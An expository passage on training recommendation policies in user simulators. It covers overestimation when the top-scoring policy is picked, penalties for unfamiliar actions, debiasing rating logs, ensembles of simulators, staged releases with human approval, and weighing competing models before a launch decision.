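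Searching can still be worthwhile when some policies are better than others. If their true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner among 100 candidates scores about 2.8 above average, but its true value is only about 0.6 above average. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score is about 4.3 above average and its true value about 0.9. The extra search finds a slightly better policy but increases the overestimate of its value from about 2.2 to 3.4.

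The danger is greater when the simulator is least accurate about unfamiliar policies. Suppose 50 familiar policies each have a true value of 0 and simulation errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 50 unfamiliar ones each have a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The policy with the highest simulated score is then an unfamiliar one more than 99 per cent of the time. Its score averages about 3.5, although its true value is lower than that of every familiar policy.

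Reinforcement learning can try far more policies than this. Many of them are nearly identical and share errors, so the gap grows more slowly than it would if the errors were independent. But the algorithm keeps moving towards higher scores, whether they come from real improvements or from mistakes in the simulator. One precaution is to score the winning policy again in a second simulator built from different data. The second score is unbiased if the two simulators' errors are independent, but if both simulators make the same mistake, it will falsely appear to confirm the first.

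### Penalising unfamiliar actions

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early transfer to a live platform, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The researchers simulated customers who search for products and then buy something, turn the page or leave. They trained a second model to distinguish the simulated records from real ones, and rewarded the simulated customers when it failed. They trained the customers together with a model of the search engine's policy so that the customers would respond sensibly to more than one way of ranking.

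Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator was more accurate for policies that resembled the old one, but such policies offered little improvement. A powerful learning algorithm could easily find a policy that did well in the simulator and badly on the site. They therefore reduced the reward for unusual actions. An action here is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and most past actions had been small, so they used

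adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ · max(size of action − μ, 0))

With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the penalty cuts the value of a purchase from 1 to 0.5 if the action has a size of 1.01. On the live site, the policy trained with this penalty led to more sales than the one trained without it. The method relies on the assumption that unfamiliar actions are large. A small action could still combine the numbers in a way that no customer had ever seen, and it would not be penalized.

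The researchers then compared the penalised policy with two policies trained by ordinary supervised learning on the same records. Customers bought something on 10.1 per cent of result pages under the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 per cent under the other two. This is good evidence that training in a simulator can work, but the comparison did not include Taobao's usual ranking, so it does not show an improvement over that.

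Simulators also go out of date. Shi and colleagues trained policies on one day's data and tested them in new simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy trained with a simpler method of imitating customers did worse than random after a month. Policies trained with the main method lost their advantage more slowly, though this test involved no live customers.

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises Virtual-Taobao for recommending an abstract list of numbers instead of specific products, and for not letting the platform's action affect what the user does in the next round. Such a simulator cannot represent a customer who slowly loses patience. The live test measured sales, which do not show whether people were happy with what they bought, returned it, or could have found it more cheaply elsewhere.

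### Correcting the records before fitting the simulator

Taobao collected about 400 million records by showing some of its customers results from a random policy. Most researchers have only ordinary logs, in which people rated what they chose to rate. In a Yahoo dataset, 24.6 per cent of such ratings were five stars, compared with 2.6 per cent when people rated items picked at random. Simulated users based on the ordinary ratings would like far too much of what they see.

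Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, corrected for this in four steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each rating would appear in the log.
2. Fit a model that predicts everyone's ratings, dividing the error on each recorded rating by that probability.
3. Have the simulated user click on any item with a predicted rating above 3.
4. Train the recommender on these simulated users.

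Suppose 20 of 100 people would give a film five stars and 80 would give it two, so the true average is 2.6. Half of those who love it leave a rating, but only a tenth of the others do. The log then contains ten fives and eight twos, with an average of about 3.7. Weighting each rating by one divided by the probability that it was left counts each five twice and each two ten times, which restores the average of 2.6.

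Netflix can use this weighting reliably for its artwork because it sets the probabilities itself, but here researchers have to estimate them. If they estimated that a fifth of the unimpressed viewers left ratings, the corrected average would be 3.0. If people who disliked the film never rated it, no weighting could recover their opinion. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) adds that these probabilities are hard to estimate and that hidden factors may distort them. For example, a viewer's mood might affect both whether they leave a rating and how many stars they give.

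To test the correction, Huang and colleagues trained one policy in a corrected simulator and another in an uncorrected one, then ran both in a third simulator built from ratings of randomly chosen items. The policy from the uncorrected simulator had received more clicks in training because the simulated users there clicked too readily, but it received fewer in most of the final tests.

The correction can also produce worse policies, as it did over ten recommendations in artificial data with little bias, probably because it gave a few low ratings too much weight. No live users took part in any of these tests, and suitable data are rare. *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022) identified only two public datasets with randomly chosen test items, one of which covers just 290 people.

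### Training across many simulators

A platform can build several simulators that fit the records reasonably well and look for a policy that works in all of them. This helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the example with 100 equally good policies, averaging over 15 simulators with independent errors would reduce the winner's false advantage from 2.5 to about 0.65. If half the variance of each error were common to all the simulators, the false advantage would still be 1.8, and using a thousand simulators would barely reduce it further.

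*Sim2Rec* (2023) trained a policy across 15 simulators and added two safeguards, one of which is a penalty for actions whose results are uncertain. Suppose one action has an average value of 1.5 across the simulators with a spread of 0.8, and another has an average of 1.0 with a spread of 0.2. Subtracting the spread gives scores of 0.7 and 0.8, so the second action ranks higher. This method assumes that the simulators' estimates differ where they are wrong. The penalty could also hold back recommendations for people with unusual tastes, because there are fewer records of what they like.

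The second safeguard lets the policy adapt to each user after launch. Suppose half of all users are explorers, who click on 40 per cent of unfamiliar items, and the other half click on 10 per cent. If a new user clicks on three of the first five unfamiliar items, the chance that they are an explorer rises from 50 to about 97 per cent. The policy can then offer them more variety.

A policy trained in several simulators can adapt to real users only if they resemble the users in at least some of those simulators, and if their early behaviour provides the information the policy needs. A user's first five clicks are weak evidence of whether they will be tired of the service in six months. According to *Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, transfer easily fails because how users change is hard to predict and depends on the type of recommendation.

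Sim2Rec was tested live for seven days at Didi, a ride-hailing company, where its policy achieved a gain of 6.9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a baseline. But when the researchers removed parts of the method, the policy learned to exploit errors shared by all 15 simulators, so using many simulators was not enough protection on its own.

The users in this test were drivers, and the policy's reward was orders minus cost. A driver might complete more orders because the recommendations were helpful, or because they led the driver to work longer hours for little extra pay. The reward does not distinguish these cases, and a week is too short to see whether drivers burn out or leave.

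### Limiting the changes and releasing them in stages

In a staged release, a platform gives a new policy to perhaps 1 per cent of users, then 5, then 25, and stops if something goes wrong. A small holdout group stays on the old policy. A staged release protects users from any mistake in the simulator if the harm appears early and the platform can reverse it. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra advertisements, so each stage would have looked better than the final result. A holdout group also does not show the loss of creators, who may not come back if the platform restores the old policy.

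*SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system at the Chinese platform Kuaishou, combines staged testing with strict limits on what the simulation can change. It uses a language model to check product lists for problems such as repetition from a particular shopper's point of view. A second agent then identifies why the current rules allowed them. In one case, three almost identical handheld massagers appeared in the same list because the catalogue put them in different categories.

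The system can then propose only a few kinds of change, such as merging two categories or moving a similarity threshold by at most 0.15. Each proposal has to pass four tests:

1. It fixes the cases that prompted it.
2. It causes no unexpected problems when replayed on past traffic.
3. A person responsible for the rules approves it.
4. It does well in a live A/B test, and the platform reverses it if it breaches a safety limit.

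In a month-long test on 2.5 per cent of traffic, orders rose by 0.71 per cent, clicks by 0.55 per cent and browsing depth by 0.34 per cent. The number of product categories people clicked on in a week rose by 0.48 per cent. The gains are small, but limiting the system to a narrow set of changes gives it few opportunities to exploit errors in the simulated user.

The control group kept its existing, manually written rules, so the test measures the benefit of the whole process, including frequent updates, but not how much of it came from the simulated user. In a separate check of 500 lists, the simulated user flagged 142, and human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of those. Manual inspection had found only 36 problems. Reviewers may be more likely to agree with a complaint than to raise it themselves, and they were not the shoppers who saw the lists.

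More variety and less repetition could well be good for shoppers, and the rise in categories clicked is consistent with that. But deeper browsing might mean people took longer to find what they wanted, and order counts don't measure whether they were glad they bought the items. The ContextSim deployment, which measured the share of items people viewed, has the same limitation.

*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a larger role, training a shopping assistant through whole conversations in which a simulated customer responds to its suggestions. Success is judged separately from the customer's responses, by comparing each recommendation with the products recorded as correct for that request. The assistant is therefore not rewarded for finding phrases that get a polite language model to say it is satisfied.

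In one version, the same model plays both the assistant and the customer, and training improves both roles at once, so the simulated customer could learn to be unusually helpful. Training raised a standard ranking score from 32.2 to 35.4 per cent on one collection of shopping requests and from 22.9 to 24.7 per cent on another. Both results come from stored data, so they do not show how real customers would respond to the assistant.

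### Carrying several models into the decision

All these remedies leave some uncertainty about how real people will behave. Modellers usually pick the parameter values that best fit the records and treat them as true. RecSim NG can instead draw many sets of values, drawing more often those that fit the records well. In one demonstration by Mladenov and colleagues, each simulated user has hidden tastes and a hidden sensitivity to whether recommendations are getting better or worse. The software uses the users' choices and satisfaction to sample plausible values for both. A modeller can then run every candidate policy with each set of values.

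This sampling varies only a model's parameter values, so the modeller also needs to include models with different rules, as in a robustness test.

Suppose a platform is considering a mild or a strong boost for small creators. Three provider models fit its records about equally well, and its analysts give them probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The table shows the simulated change in user welfare from the current policy over a year, in points.

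| Policy | Creators respond strongly (30%) | Creators respond weakly (40%) | Creators do not respond (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong boost | +12 | +1 | −8 | +1.6 |
| Mild boost | +5 | +2 | −1 | +2.0 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who used only the first model would choose the strong boost and risk a loss of 8 points. The mild boost has the highest average and loses little in the worst case. A platform that looked only at the worst case would keep its current policy, since every change loses points under at least one model.

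The platform can also use the table to choose a live test. An ordinary A/B test would barely affect creators, so all three models would predict nearly the same result. The platform would learn more by promoting a random group of small creators for three months and counting their new posts. If the models predict increases of 10, 2 and 0 per cent, and the test is accurate to within 1 percentage point, the result should show which model is closest.

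### Launching, testing further or abandoning the policy

The platform can now compare its options. Launching the mild boost immediately is worth 2.0 points on average, and abandoning both boosts is worth 0. If the platform tests first and the test identifies the right model, it can choose the strong boost in the first case, the mild boost in the second and no change in the third. Over a full year, that would be worth

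0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.4 points

The test takes three months, so if the benefits arrive evenly through the year, three-quarters of the 4.4 points remain, or 3.3. If running the test takes 0.2 points away from users, testing is worth 3.1 points, compared with 2.0 for launching the mild boost at once. A six-month test would be worth 4.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.0, the same as launching at once, and with any longer delay the platform should launch. The platform could also use the mild boost during the three-month test, which would add 0.5 points on average, but only if it could withdraw the boost without lasting harm or spoiling the test.

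If posting rises by about 10 per cent in the three-month test, the platform should release the strong boost in stages and keep a holdout group. A rise of about 2 per cent would favour the mild boost. If posting does not change, the platform should abandon both boosts. A result far from all three predictions, such as a large fall in posting, would mean that none of the models describes these creators well. The platform should then keep its current policy until it has a model that can explain the result.
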